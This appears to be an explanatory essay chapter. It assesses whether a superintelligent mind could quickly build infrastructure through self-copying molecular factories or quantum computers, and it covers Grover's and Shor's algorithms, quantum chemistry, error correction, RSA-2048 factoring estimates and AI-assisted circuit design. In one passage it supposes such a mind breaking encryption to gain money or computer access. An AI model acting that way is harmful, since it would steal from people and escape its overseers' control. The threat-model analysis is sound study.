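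A factory that makes its own weight in an hour, with every part going to work at once, doubles in 42 minutes. If each new part instead takes a day to install, the earlier formula for construction delays gives a doubling time of about 7 hours. With enough power and feedstock, growing from a kilogram to a million tonnes then takes nine days instead of 21 hours. Even with this tenfold slowdown, growth is very fast by the standards of any existing industry.

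### Getting the first machine

Copying can't begin until the first assembler exists. If that takes 20 years to develop, the 60 doublings needed to make a tonne of machines add only 20 hours at the bacterial rate, or two months at one doubling a day. The first tonne arrives after about 20 years either way. Yudkowsky's 1998 claim therefore depends mostly on how soon a smarter mind could build the first assembler.

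Today's microscopes place atoms far more slowly than Freitas's assembler would. At an estimated seven minutes per two-atom step, one of CBN's microscopes would need more than 450 years to place the assembler's 70 million atoms. Even that assumes it made no mistakes and had a reaction for every part, and it currently lacks some of those reactions. The finished assembler would copy itself in under two minutes.

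Getting from the first working fabricator to the first useful factory would also be slow. Phoenix says nobody can estimate with any certainty how long it would take, because engineers would have to debug and redesign each larger version. His factory's product is 2¹⁹ times as wide as the block that a single fabricator makes, so reaching that size takes 19 steps if each step doubles the width. At five hours for each doubling of mass, the building would take less than two weeks. A week of testing and repairs at each new size would add 19 weeks.

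## What a quantum computer would add

A quantum computer couldn't do any of the building and testing that leads to a first molecular factory. It could only help with the calculations, and for most calculations nobody knows how to make it beat an ordinary computer. The main exceptions are factoring large numbers, simulating quantum systems and searching. Each depends on making the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

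### How amplitudes cancel

Suppose 2 is the only one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 that passes some test. Two qubits can hold all four numbers at once, each with an amplitude of ½. Probability is the square of amplitude, so a measurement would return each number a quarter of the time.

The quantum computer applies the test to the whole combination, which flips the sign of the amplitude of any number that passes. In a sense, it has now tested all four numbers at once. But squaring removes the sign, so a measurement would still be no better than a guess.

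The next operation makes the sign count. It replaces each amplitude with twice the average of all four, minus the old amplitude.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Test flips the sign of the right answer | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Twice the average (¼), minus each amplitude | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each new amplitude is a sum of contributions from all four old ones. For the number 0, the contributions are −¼, ¼, −¼ and ¼, which cancel. For the number 2, all four are ¼, and they add up to 1. Physicists call this cancelling and adding interference. A measurement is now certain to return 2 after only one test, whereas an ordinary computer might need three tests. Lov Grover published this search method in 1996.

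### Factoring

Peter Shor had found a more dramatic use two years earlier. Much of modern encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a large number on an ordinary computer. Shor turned factoring into the problem of finding how often a sequence repeats. In the case of 15, the successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the remainders repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

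An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which can be hundreds of digits long if the number to be factored is that long. A quantum computer calculates the remainders for a huge range of powers in one combination. It then applies the quantum Fourier transform, which cancels nearly all the amplitudes except those from which the period can be worked out. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of digits, while the number needed by the best known classical methods grows faster than any polynomial. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method doesn't exist.

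A mind with such a machine could read encrypted messages and forge digital signatures until people switched to codes that don't depend on factoring. It might use this to get money or access to computers, but factoring wouldn't help it design a molecular assembler.

### The limit on search

Shor's method works because the remainders repeat. An unstructured search has no such pattern, and testing a wrong case rules out only that case. With *N* cases, each starts with an amplitude of 1/√*N*, and at first each round of Grover's method adds about 2/√*N* to the amplitude of the right one. The search therefore takes about (π/4)√*N* rounds. For a million cases that is 785, compared with an average of 500,000 tests on an ordinary computer. The search also has to stop on time, because twice as many rounds would shrink the right case's amplitude back to almost nothing.

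This quadratic speed-up is essentially the best possible. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein et al., 1996; journal version 1997) proved that no quantum algorithm can find the answer in far fewer than √*N* tests.

The argument compares a list with one right answer to a list with none. Suppose an algorithm applies the test *T* times. Each application can cover all *N* cases at once, but their squared amplitudes add up to at most 1. Over the whole run, the total is at most *T*, so at least one case gets *T*/*N* or less. If the right answer is that case, its presence changes the computer's final state by at most about *T*/√*N*. If *T* is much smaller than √*N*, the final state is therefore almost the same with or without a right answer, and no measurement can reliably distinguish the two lists.

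This limits hopes for general problem solving, because people can write a great many problems as searches. For NP-complete problems, such as many kinds of scheduling, a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst cases. Grover's method searches 2¹⁰⁰ cases in about 2⁵⁰ rounds, which is far fewer, but the time still grows exponentially, doubling with every two yes-or-no choices added to the problem.

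Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, complains in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* that many popular articles suggest a quantum computer could try all the solutions in parallel. He concludes from the 1997 bound that no brute-force quantum method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. As Bennett and colleagues stress, the bound doesn't rule out a method that exploits a particular problem's structure. A smarter mind might find such a method, but the same structure might also allow a fast classical one.

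Grover's method would square the number of cases a mind could search in a given number of steps. A mind that could check every 20-move plan without it could check every 40-move plan with it, provided each check took no longer. Chess programs already get about the same gain, at best, from alpha–beta pruning, a classical method that skips moves that can't affect the result. Kasparov was a close match for Deep Blue while looking at far fewer positions, because he knew which moves to ignore. Grover's method helps with unstructured search, but a smart mind gains most by avoiding that kind of search.

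### Searching 2⁸⁰ cases

The comparison also depends on the time per step, which is much longer on a quantum computer. Suppose a search has 2⁸⁰ cases, about 1.2 × 10²⁴. An ordinary system that makes 10¹⁸ checks a second checks them all in 14 days. Grover's method needs about 860 billion iterations.

| Machine | Time per iteration | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10¹⁸ checks a second | – | 14 days |
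| Quantum, very fast | 1 microsecond | 10 days |
| Quantum, fast | 1 millisecond | 27 years |
| Quantum, lowest published estimate | 17 milliseconds | 465 years |
| Quantum, published estimate for a real task | 440 milliseconds | 12,000 years |

Both published estimates come from *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), by Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google. They assumed superconducting qubits and the most widely studied error-correcting code. One round of error correction takes about a microsecond, and the basic logic gate takes 165 rounds, or about 170 microseconds. They couldn't imagine a worthwhile search with fewer than 100 of these gates per iteration, and 100 gates take 17 milliseconds. The 440-millisecond estimate is for one step of an optimization method they had worked out in detail.

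The one-microsecond machine would therefore have to finish a whole iteration in the time that Babbush and colleagues allow for a single round of error correction. They think extra hardware could make the gates ten to a hundred times faster. With gates a hundred times faster, the search would take nearly five years. A thousandfold speedup, which they say would probably need a significant breakthrough, would reduce that to about 170 days, still 12 times as long as the ordinary system takes.

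The ordinary system's speed is realistic, at least for simple checks. The computers that maintain the digital currency Bitcoin search for a number that passes a test, and the best known method is trial and error. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) gives the difficulty in January 2025 as about 2⁷⁹ checks for each success. The network succeeds about every ten minutes, so it makes about 10²¹ checks a second, a thousand times as many as the ordinary system in the example. With the efficient chips listed in the paper, 10¹⁸ checks a second would take about 17.5 megawatts.

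Splitting a search among *k* quantum computers makes it only √*k* times faster, because each machine has *N*/*k* cases to search and needs √(*N*/*k*) iterations. Cutting the search from 465 years to 14 days would require about 150 million error-corrected quantum computers. By comparison, a thousand ordinary computers finish a search a thousand times sooner than one does.

This is why Dallaire-Demers, whose research the company BTQ Technologies funded, gets such extreme figures for Bitcoin. He estimates that each iteration needs about 300,000 resource-intensive gates, and the search has to finish within ten minutes. A fleet of quantum computers that could meet that deadline would need around 10²³ physical qubits and 10²⁵ watts, which is about 3 percent of the Sun's output.

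With a quadratic speed-up, a quantum computer always finishes before an ordinary one if the problem is large enough. Babbush and colleagues calculated how long the quantum computer has to run before it catches up. If it needs *M* iterations of *t*<sub>Q</sub> each, and an ordinary computer needs *M*² checks of *t*<sub>C</sub> each, the two finish together when *M* = *t*<sub>Q</sub>/*t*<sub>C</sub>, after *t*<sub>Q</sub>²/*t*<sub>C</sub>. For larger speed-ups, the catch-up time is much shorter. The table uses their figures of 17 milliseconds per quantum iteration and 33 nanoseconds per ordinary check.

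| Speed-up | Against one processor | Ordinary side 1,000 times faster | Ordinary side a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (*M*² checks become *M*) | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Cubic (*M*³ become *M*) | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Quartic (*M*⁴ become *M*) | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

A quantum computer that took 17 milliseconds per iteration would catch up with the example's machine, which makes 10¹⁸ checks a second, only on searches that took both machines more than five million years. The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) also describes Grover's method as unlikely to give a practical advantage any time soon.

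Better circuit design can reduce the computation each iteration needs. Reeves, Sopkin and Searles (2026), in *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle*, designed a quantum search for the number that generates a world in the computer game Minecraft. By redesigning the arithmetic, they cut the two-qubit gates in each check from about 2 million to 49,000. But they point out that players' software can recover such numbers classically by exploiting the generator's structure, without trying every candidate.

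Stoudenmire and Waintal make a more general version of this objection in *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (2023). The 1997 bound treats the test as a black box, but whoever programs the quantum computer has to know the test's circuit. Stoudenmire and Waintal give a classical algorithm that uses this circuit and is sometimes faster than Grover's, so they think a quantum advantage has to be shown case by case. Grover's algorithm probably still needs fewer steps than a classical one to break a good cipher, which engineers design to have no usable structure.

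The long times in the first table come from today's designs for error-corrected machines, and physics allows much shorter ones. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, derives a minimum energy of roughly √*N* × ħ/*t* for a search that takes time *t*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For 2⁸⁰ cases in one second that is about 10⁻²² joules, which is negligible. He assumes that the test is already available in a suitable physical form, and nobody knows how to build such a machine for a useful problem. A smarter mind could perhaps make the iterations much faster, but it couldn't greatly reduce their number.

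### Whether molecular design needs a quantum computer

Of the three uses, simulation is the most relevant to nanotechnology. In the early 1980s Feynman pointed out that simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer seems to take effort that grows exponentially with the system's size, and he suggested using a quantum machine instead. Each qubit can record whether an electron occupies one particular state in a molecule. A common model of the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of metal atoms that some bacteria use to make fertilizer from air, takes 152 qubits. Storing the full state of those qubits on an ordinary computer could take up to 6 × 10⁴⁵ numbers.

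Chemists most often want a molecule's ground-state energy, the lowest it can have, because differences in energy largely determine which reactions happen and how fast. The quantum method for this has three steps:

1. Prepare the qubits in an approximate guess at the ground state.
2. Apply operations that imitate the forces between the electrons, and read off an energy.
3. Repeat until the result is the lowest energy, since each run may return a higher one.

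If the squared overlap between the guess and the true ground state is one in a thousand, the third step takes about a thousand repetitions. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that for clusters of iron and sulphur, the overlap with a simple guess fell exponentially as the number of metal atoms grew. For the FeMo-cofactor it was about one in ten million. A classical calculation can supply a better guess, but a calculation that supplies a good enough guess may also be able to find the energy without a quantum computer.

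Lee and colleagues also looked at how the computation needed for good classical approximations grows with the size of the molecule. For many ordinary molecules it grew polynomially, and sometimes almost in proportion to size. They concluded that nobody has yet found evidence of an exponential speed-up across chemistry in general. They didn't rule it out for particular molecules, and they thought smaller speed-ups could still be valuable. The group included researchers from Google's and Amazon's quantum computing projects, who had no obvious reason to want this result.

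The FeMo-cofactor became a weaker argument for quantum computers in January 2026. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated its ground-state energy on ordinary computers. Chemists had often treated this as beyond classical methods, and one earlier attempt was off by about 63 kilocalories per mole. Zhai and colleagues put their uncertainty at about 1.25 kilocalories per mole, close to the usual target of 1, known as chemical accuracy.

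They succeeded by realizing that the molecule has many competing states, each fairly simple. They started from 78,750 arrangements of the electrons, discarded the poor ones with quick calculations and ran the slow calculations only on the few that remained. The final figure is an extrapolation, and they admit that no formal theory supports their method of extrapolating.

The main calculations would take under a minute on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, if it ran at perfect efficiency. Avoiding the extrapolation would take about 23 hours, compared with a recent estimate of 8.6 hours for a quantum computer that nobody has yet built. Both times are hypothetical, and both will probably fall. The new insight also helps the quantum method by supplying a starting guess that would need only a handful of repetitions instead of ten million.

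Most of Drexler's parts would be easier to calculate than the FeMo-cofactor. Diamond capped with hydrogen is chemically similar to the alkanes, the simple hydrocarbons in petrol and wax. Lee and colleagues found that the computation needed for alkanes grows almost in proportion to the size of the molecule. Chemical accuracy means an error of about 0.04 electronvolts. An error of that size in an energy barrier changes the predicted lifetime of a site at room temperature by a factor of about five. A designer can allow for this by choosing a site with a higher barrier.

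Quantum simulation would help more with the reactions that build the parts. Broken bonds leave unpaired electrons, which the standard approximations handle badly, and metal catalysts have the same problem. But even chemical accuracy isn't always enough. The competing bonds for CBN's first tool differed in strength by only about 0.03 electronvolts, so a calculation that accurate couldn't have shown which was stronger.

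Lee and colleagues drew no conclusion about simulating molecules in motion, where a quantum computer might have a larger advantage, but they noted that classical physics often describes heavy atoms well enough. A quantum computer wouldn't remove the other limits of simulation, such as not knowing which atoms are on a microscope's tip. It could save a molecular designer some failed attempts, but designing stiff hydrocarbon machinery doesn't seem to require one.

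### Machine learning

In Yudkowsky's 1998 loop, a quantum computer would be most useful if it could run or train the AI itself. There is little evidence that it could. Babbush and colleagues reported that the most rigorous results in optimization and machine learning showed either a large speed-up on contrived problems or a smaller one, often quadratic, on a broad range of problems. Their analysis of search also applies to these quadratic speed-ups, because ordinary computers can split most of that work among themselves too.

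They mention a few larger speed-ups. Matthew Hastings found a quartic one for tensor principal component analysis, a way to pick out a faint pattern in noisy data. By their table, a quartic speed-up could give a quantum computer an advantage within minutes of running time. They also thought quantum methods for solving systems of equations might give somewhat more than a quadratic speed-up in some applications. Their survey of the field is brief and dates from 2020, so there may be better results that it missed or that came later.

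Loading the data into the machine is a separate problem. If a language model's training text has ten trillion words and a quantum computer spends one 170-microsecond gate on each, reading the text once would take 54 years. Quantum methods therefore look more promising for problems with a short description and a long calculation, such as finding the energy of a molecule, than for learning from large collections of text or images.

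### How far it counts as fast infrastructure

A quantum computer counts as fast infrastructure more plausibly under the 1998 essay, which required only more computing power, than under Yudkowsky's 2008 definition. But Babbush and colleagues' gate time is about half a million times longer than one clock cycle of an ordinary processor, so a quantum computer would be extremely slow on any task without a known quantum algorithm.

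The 1997 bound shows that a quantum computer's amplitudes don't act like separate processors whose individual results can be read out. The basketball in the 1998 essay, with its septillions of quantum-computing elements, is therefore misleading, because it suggests that quantum matter contains enormous processing power that a mind could put to any use.

Kurzweil's hopes in *The Singularity Is Near* were more modest, since he expected quantum computers to suit only certain special problems. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a blog post reviewing the book, Aaronson quibbled with its discussion of quantum computing but approved of Kurzweil's decision not to base any conclusions on quantum computing. Aaronson also said he had never taken for granted that anyone could build quantum computers.

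Aaronson disagreed with Kurzweil mainly about timing, and wasn't convinced that the singularity would come by 2045, or even by 2300. He also doubted that future minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a dog's. He argued that above a certain threshold, every computer can simulate every other, though perhaps much more slowly. He thought a person whose mind ran at ten thousand times our speed would be impressive, but we could still follow what they did in extreme slow motion. The same applies to a quantum computer, because an ordinary computer can simulate it given enough time and memory.

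Aaronson's argument limits what a mind could compute in principle, but it doesn't rule out one that is far faster than ours in practice. Adding ordinary hardware is a better way to get that speed than building a quantum computer, because it helps with any problem that divides into parts.

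## How near useful quantum computers are

Breaking RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, by factoring a 2,048-bit number would take billions of quantum operations. On Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, Helios, a two-qubit operation typically fails about once in 1,250 tries, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026). Without error correction, a long calculation would therefore go wrong almost at once. How soon quantum computers become useful depends mostly on how efficiently engineers can correct these errors.

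### How error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips independently with probability *p*, the vote is wrong only when at least two flip, which has a probability of 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 1 percent, the vote is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time.

A quantum computer can't copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys the combination it holds. Engineers get round both problems by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones and measuring only how neighbouring qubits compare:

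1. The machine puts a group of data qubits into a joint state that represents one logical qubit.
2. Extra qubits interact with a few data qubits each, and the machine measures the extra qubits. The results show whether the data qubits still agree in the right way, but reveal nothing about the logical qubit's amplitudes.
3. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, works out which errors most likely caused any disagreement.
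4. The computer keeps track of the corrections, and the machine repeats the checks.

The code needs one set of checks for bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and another for phase flips, which reverse the sign of an amplitude. If a qubit has only partly flipped, the check forces it either back to its proper state or into a full flip, which the decoder can then correct.

A code's distance, *d*, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check noticing. A good decoder can correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors, so distance 7 protects against any three. But a larger code also has more parts that can fail, including the checks. According to the threshold theorem, enlarging the code helps only if the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold *p*<sub>th</sub>. The logical error rate is then roughly proportional to

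(*p*/*p*<sub>th</sub>)^((*d* + 1)/2)

Each increase of two in the distance therefore divides the logical error rate by *p*<sub>th</sub>/*p*, a ratio physicists call Λ. When *p* is above the threshold *p*<sub>th</sub>, encoding is "self defeating", according to the introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019). *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) reports simulated thresholds between about 0.5 and 1.1 percent per gate.

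The surface code is the most widely studied quantum error-correcting code. Its qubits sit on a grid and interact only with their neighbours. A code of distance *d* uses *d*² data qubits and *d*² − 1 checking qubits, or 2*d*² − 1 in all, so distance 7 takes 97. The number of qubits needed to make the error rate a billion times lower than at distance 7 depends strongly on Λ.

| Λ | Increases of two in distance | Final distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
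|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 67 | 8,977 |
| 4 | 15 | 37 | 2,737 |
| 10 | 9 | 25 | 1,249 |

Halving the physical error rate doubles Λ. Raising Λ from 2 to 4 cuts the number of qubits needed by about 70 percent, so engineers gain a lot from improving each qubit before adding more.

### What the machines have done

Google's Willow chip gave the first clear demonstration that a larger surface code makes fewer errors. Its qubits are superconducting circuits, which work only near absolute zero. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI and collaborators used 101 of the chip's 105 qubits to make one logical qubit of distance 7. It had an error in 0.143 percent of cycles, and the error rate fell by a factor (Λ) of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two. The logical qubit kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. The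 team calculated that an error rate of one in a million would require distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one.

In October 2026 Quantinuum reported a much larger Λ. Its Helios computer holds barium ions in electric fields and moves them so that any two can interact directly. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used colour codes, which need fewer qubits than the surface code at the same distance. Each run stored one logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks.

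| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 in a million |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 in a million |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 in a million |

Lavasani and colleagues put Λ at 12. The error rate fell 14-fold between distances 3 and 5, but only about 8-fold between 5 and 7. The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on three failures, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 15 in a million. Even so, the result is a large improvement over Willow, which had 772 errors per million rounds in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. That is about 150 times the rate measured at distance 7.

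These tests only stored information, but a computer also has to operate on its logical qubits. In a separate test at distance 5, operations on two logical qubits failed about 7 times in 100,000, compared with 95 in 100,000 for unprotected ions. Helios is too small for the same test at distance 7, which would need two blocks of 73 qubits.

The team also tested only Clifford gates, a set of operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. A useful quantum computer needs at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate, which uses up qubits specially prepared in "magic states". The computer also needs a decoder that keeps up while the calculation runs. Lavasani and colleagues name both as the next things to demonstrate.

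Thomas Wong of Creighton University told New Scientist that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). The article also reports Quantinuum's projection that about 30,000 physical qubits, roughly 300 times as many as Helios has, could supply 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. If each increase in code distance kept cutting the error rate by a factor of 12 (Λ = 12), six more increases would bring it close to one in a trillion, but nobody has tested colour codes anywhere near that large.

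Other machines hold uncharged atoms in laser beams. *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made 48 logical qubits from up to 280 atoms and ran 228 two-qubit operations on them. A later experiment used up to 448 atoms and achieved a Λ of about 2.1 over four rounds of checks. Researchers have also trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but they did not compute with them.

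In July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago claimed a quantum advantage, meaning a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. IBM (2026) says its superconducting machine ran 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes. The task, drawing random samples from a distribution that is hard to reproduce classically, is a benchmark with no direct use. Earlier experiments of this kind were hard to verify, but this time the researchers could calculate a minimum for the fidelity, a measure of how closely the machine's state matched the intended one. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) gives that minimum as 0.349, where 1 would be perfect.

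IBM calls this error correction, but the paper describes detecting errors and discarding the runs that had them. That works only for fairly short calculations. If half the runs of one calculation can be kept, only about one in a thousand can be kept for a calculation ten times as long. Claims of quantum advantage can fail when someone finds a better classical method. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) reported in June that advances in classical algorithms had weakened one such claim.

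### What it takes to break RSA-2048

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that Shor's algorithm would need 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a superconducting grid with an error rate of 0.1 percent and one round of error checks every microsecond. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a run time of under a week. He made the same assumptions about the hardware, so the reduction in qubits came entirely from better algorithms and error-correcting codes.

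The main improvement was in the arithmetic. Earlier methods stored 2,048-bit numbers in full. Gidney built on a method that keeps only the remainders after division by many small primes. For example, 23 is the only whole number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. Multiplying two numbers only requires multiplying their remainders. The quantum computer can work through about 20,000 primes one at a time and add each result to a short, approximate total. This reduced the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. Gidney also stored idle logical qubits in a denser code and used a more compact way to prepare magic states.

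Gidney's design needs fewer qubits but runs for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is about 7 million qubit-days, and a million qubits for five days is 5 million. Most of the reduction in qubits therefore came from the longer run rather than from less total work. That approach makes sense while qubits are scarce.

Estimates from 2026 are much lower, but they assume different hardware:

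- In *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), superconducting qubits have links to distant parts of the machine, which allows denser codes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a chip with ten such links per qubit could be harder to make well than a larger, simpler one.
- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, get denser codes by using lasers to move atoms next to one another.
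- Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use superconducting circuits designed so that bit flips are extremely rare, which leaves mainly phase flips to correct.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Million qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 7 |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | about 5 days | 5 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | 1 month | 3 |
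| The same, with more qubits | 139,000 | 1 week | 1 |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 10 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 |

Cain and colleagues also describe machines with only 11,000 to 14,000 atoms, but these would take years to factor one number. Their estimates assume a round of checks every millisecond, while recent experiments with atoms took several milliseconds per round. The cat-qubit estimate requires a qubit to go about a hundred years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips happened about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

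*Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) calculates that, at the error rates measured on superconducting machines, the median requirement is about 4.6 times the conventional figure. The plausible range spans a factor of about forty, because the requirement rises steeply as the error rate approaches the threshold.

Pappalardo and colleagues' machine would run 1,433 logical qubits for nearly eight hours per attempt, with a million rounds of error checks a second. That is about 40 trillion chances for an error, so each logical qubit can fail only about once in 40 trillion rounds. Helios's error rate is 200 million times too high. If Λ stayed at 12, eight more increases in distance would lower it enough, and each logical qubit would then need about 800 physical ones. The larger obstacle is building more than a million ion qubits and running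 them fast enough. *The Pinnacle Architecture* estimates that a million ions would take nearly three months, with an error rate of 0.01 percent and one round every millisecond.

### What more intelligence could speed up

AI has so far accelerated circuit design more clearly than any other part of the work. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues report using a language model to search for improvements to Gidney's method. The largest improvement came from looking up values for as many as 24 primes together instead of one at a time. The new circuits need up to 78.6 percent fewer Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the computing resources required. One circuit uses 2,433 logical qubits and just under a billion Toffoli gates. The lowest product of qubit count and Toffoli gate count fell by 70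 percent.

These savings are in logical qubits and gates, and the team didn't work out how many physical qubits the circuits would need. Some errors in the compressed arithmetic have a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, so random simulations would almost never reveal them. The team instead proved limits on how often they could occur.

In *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, the Czech technology site Lupa.cz describes a similar project by Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum computing company QuEra. On eight tasks, language models reduced a combined measure of qubits and running time by factors from about 4 to more than 9,100. The largest reductions may partly reflect reference designs that nobody had tried hard to improve. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports that its language-model method needs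 far fewer simulations than earlier AI methods. A computer can check each proposed circuit, so this work doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments.

AI decoders have brought smaller gains. On Willow's data, a neural network had an error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle, compared with 0.171 percent for the best conventional decoder, which raised Λ from 2.04 to 2.14. In the surface code, that would reduce the number of qubits needed for a billionfold improvement by 12 percent, from 8,977 to 7,937. But the network took 24 microseconds to decode each 1.1-microsecond cycle, which is too slow to keep up with the processor. At distance 5, a conventional decoder that could keep up had an error rate of 0.35 percent per cycle, compared with 0.27 percent when the neural network decoded the same data afterwards.

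On Helios the neural networks were fast enough but made more mistakes. At distance 5 they failed in 37 and 29 runs, compared with 17 for the best conventional decoder. They were trained on simulated data, so training on real data might help.

The evidence for AI-assisted calibration is thinner. Google Quantum AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to fit a conventional decoder to the chip's noise. Other software predicted which frequencies tiny defects in the chip would disturb, so that the qubits could avoid those frequencies. Λ averaged 2.18 over 15 hours of tests. The error rate was not appreciably lower right after a recalibration than just before it, so recalibrating more often would probably have helped little.

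Better software can't remove the need for more hardware. Li and colleagues' most compact circuit uses 1,306 logical qubits. Even if every physical qubit were perfect, that circuit would need 13 times as many qubits as Helios has.

Google partly credits better fabrication for the longer lifetimes of Willow's qubits. Engineers have to manufacture each new superconducting chip and then cool it to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero, and the cooling typically takes a day or more. Better predictions could avoid some of these rounds of manufacturing and cooling, but nobody can know a chip's defects before it is made.

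Quantum computers built from atoms don't need such cold refrigerators, but they have other bottlenecks. Cain and colleagues point out that accurate two-qubit operations have so far covered regions of only a few hundred atoms, because they need intense laser light. They suggest sweeping one laser beam across the array, since the laser is currently put to use only 0.1 percent of the time. Engineers also have to speed up measurement and combine abilities that different laboratories have shown separately.

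Testing also gets slower as the machines improve. An error that happens once in a trillion rounds takes about 12 days to appear on a superconducting machine with microsecond rounds, and would take about 160 years on an ion machine with five-millisecond rounds. Running a thousand logical qubits side by side would shorten the ion machine's wait to two months, but those qubits would have to be built first. Lavasani and colleagues expect engineers to rely more on indirect estimates, which are much quicker but can miss rare faults.

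### The case that large machines won't work

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks large quantum computers may be impossible. In his lecture abstract *My Twenty-One Quantum Years* (2026), he lists correlated errors among his reasons. The usual formula for the logical error rate assumes that physical errors are mostly independent. If each of four qubits independently fails once in a thousand rounds, all four fail together once in a trillion rounds. If a common cause makes them fail together once in a million rounds, that is a million times more often. A larger code helps little if the cause also affects a larger area.

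Kalai's other main argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. In an abstract for the lecture archive PIRSA, he argues that noisy machines of intermediate size can reliably produce only results from a very simple class. He concludes that these machines can't correct errors well. In the recorded debate *Quantum Duel*, from learned.cz, he adds that large machines would have to be built on good error correction at the intermediate scale.

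This gives his theory a testable consequence, and recent tests have gone against it. Willow and Helios are intermediate machines, and on both, larger codes had fewer errors. Lavasani and colleagues also looked for errors correlated over time, and found that the results of Helios's checks were significantly correlated only within the same round or between neighbouring rounds. Kalai could still reply that one logical qubit of distance 7 falls well short of the quality that large calculations need.

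Willow did show the kind of error he worries about. Google's team ran a simpler code, which corrects either bit flips or phase flips but not both, at distances up to 29. The error rate stopped falling at about 1 in 10 billion, because roughly once an hour a burst of errors hit about 30 neighbouring qubits. The team didn't know the cause. On earlier chips, high-energy impacts had caused bursts about every ten seconds, and the engineers say that redesigning the circuits reduced them. This suggests that such bursts are an engineering problem rather than a law of nature. But Helios ran only 580,000 rounds at distance 7, so bursts as rare as Willow's, one in 3 billion cycles, would probably not have appeared.

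Scott Aaronson, who has debated Kalai for years, said in an interview on longform.social that Kalai's path to being proved right has been "getting narrower and narrower". He suspects Kalai starts from the belief that quantum computing is impossible and works backwards to the kind of noise that would make it impossible.

Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, argued in 2018 that nobody could ever control the roughly 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying amplitudes of a 1,000-qubit machine. The usual answer is that engineers control operations on one or two qubits at a time rather than setting each amplitude, and that error-correction checks turn small drifts into full flips that a decoder can correct. Similarly, a thousand tossed coins have about 10³⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, but nobody has to adjust those probabilities separately.

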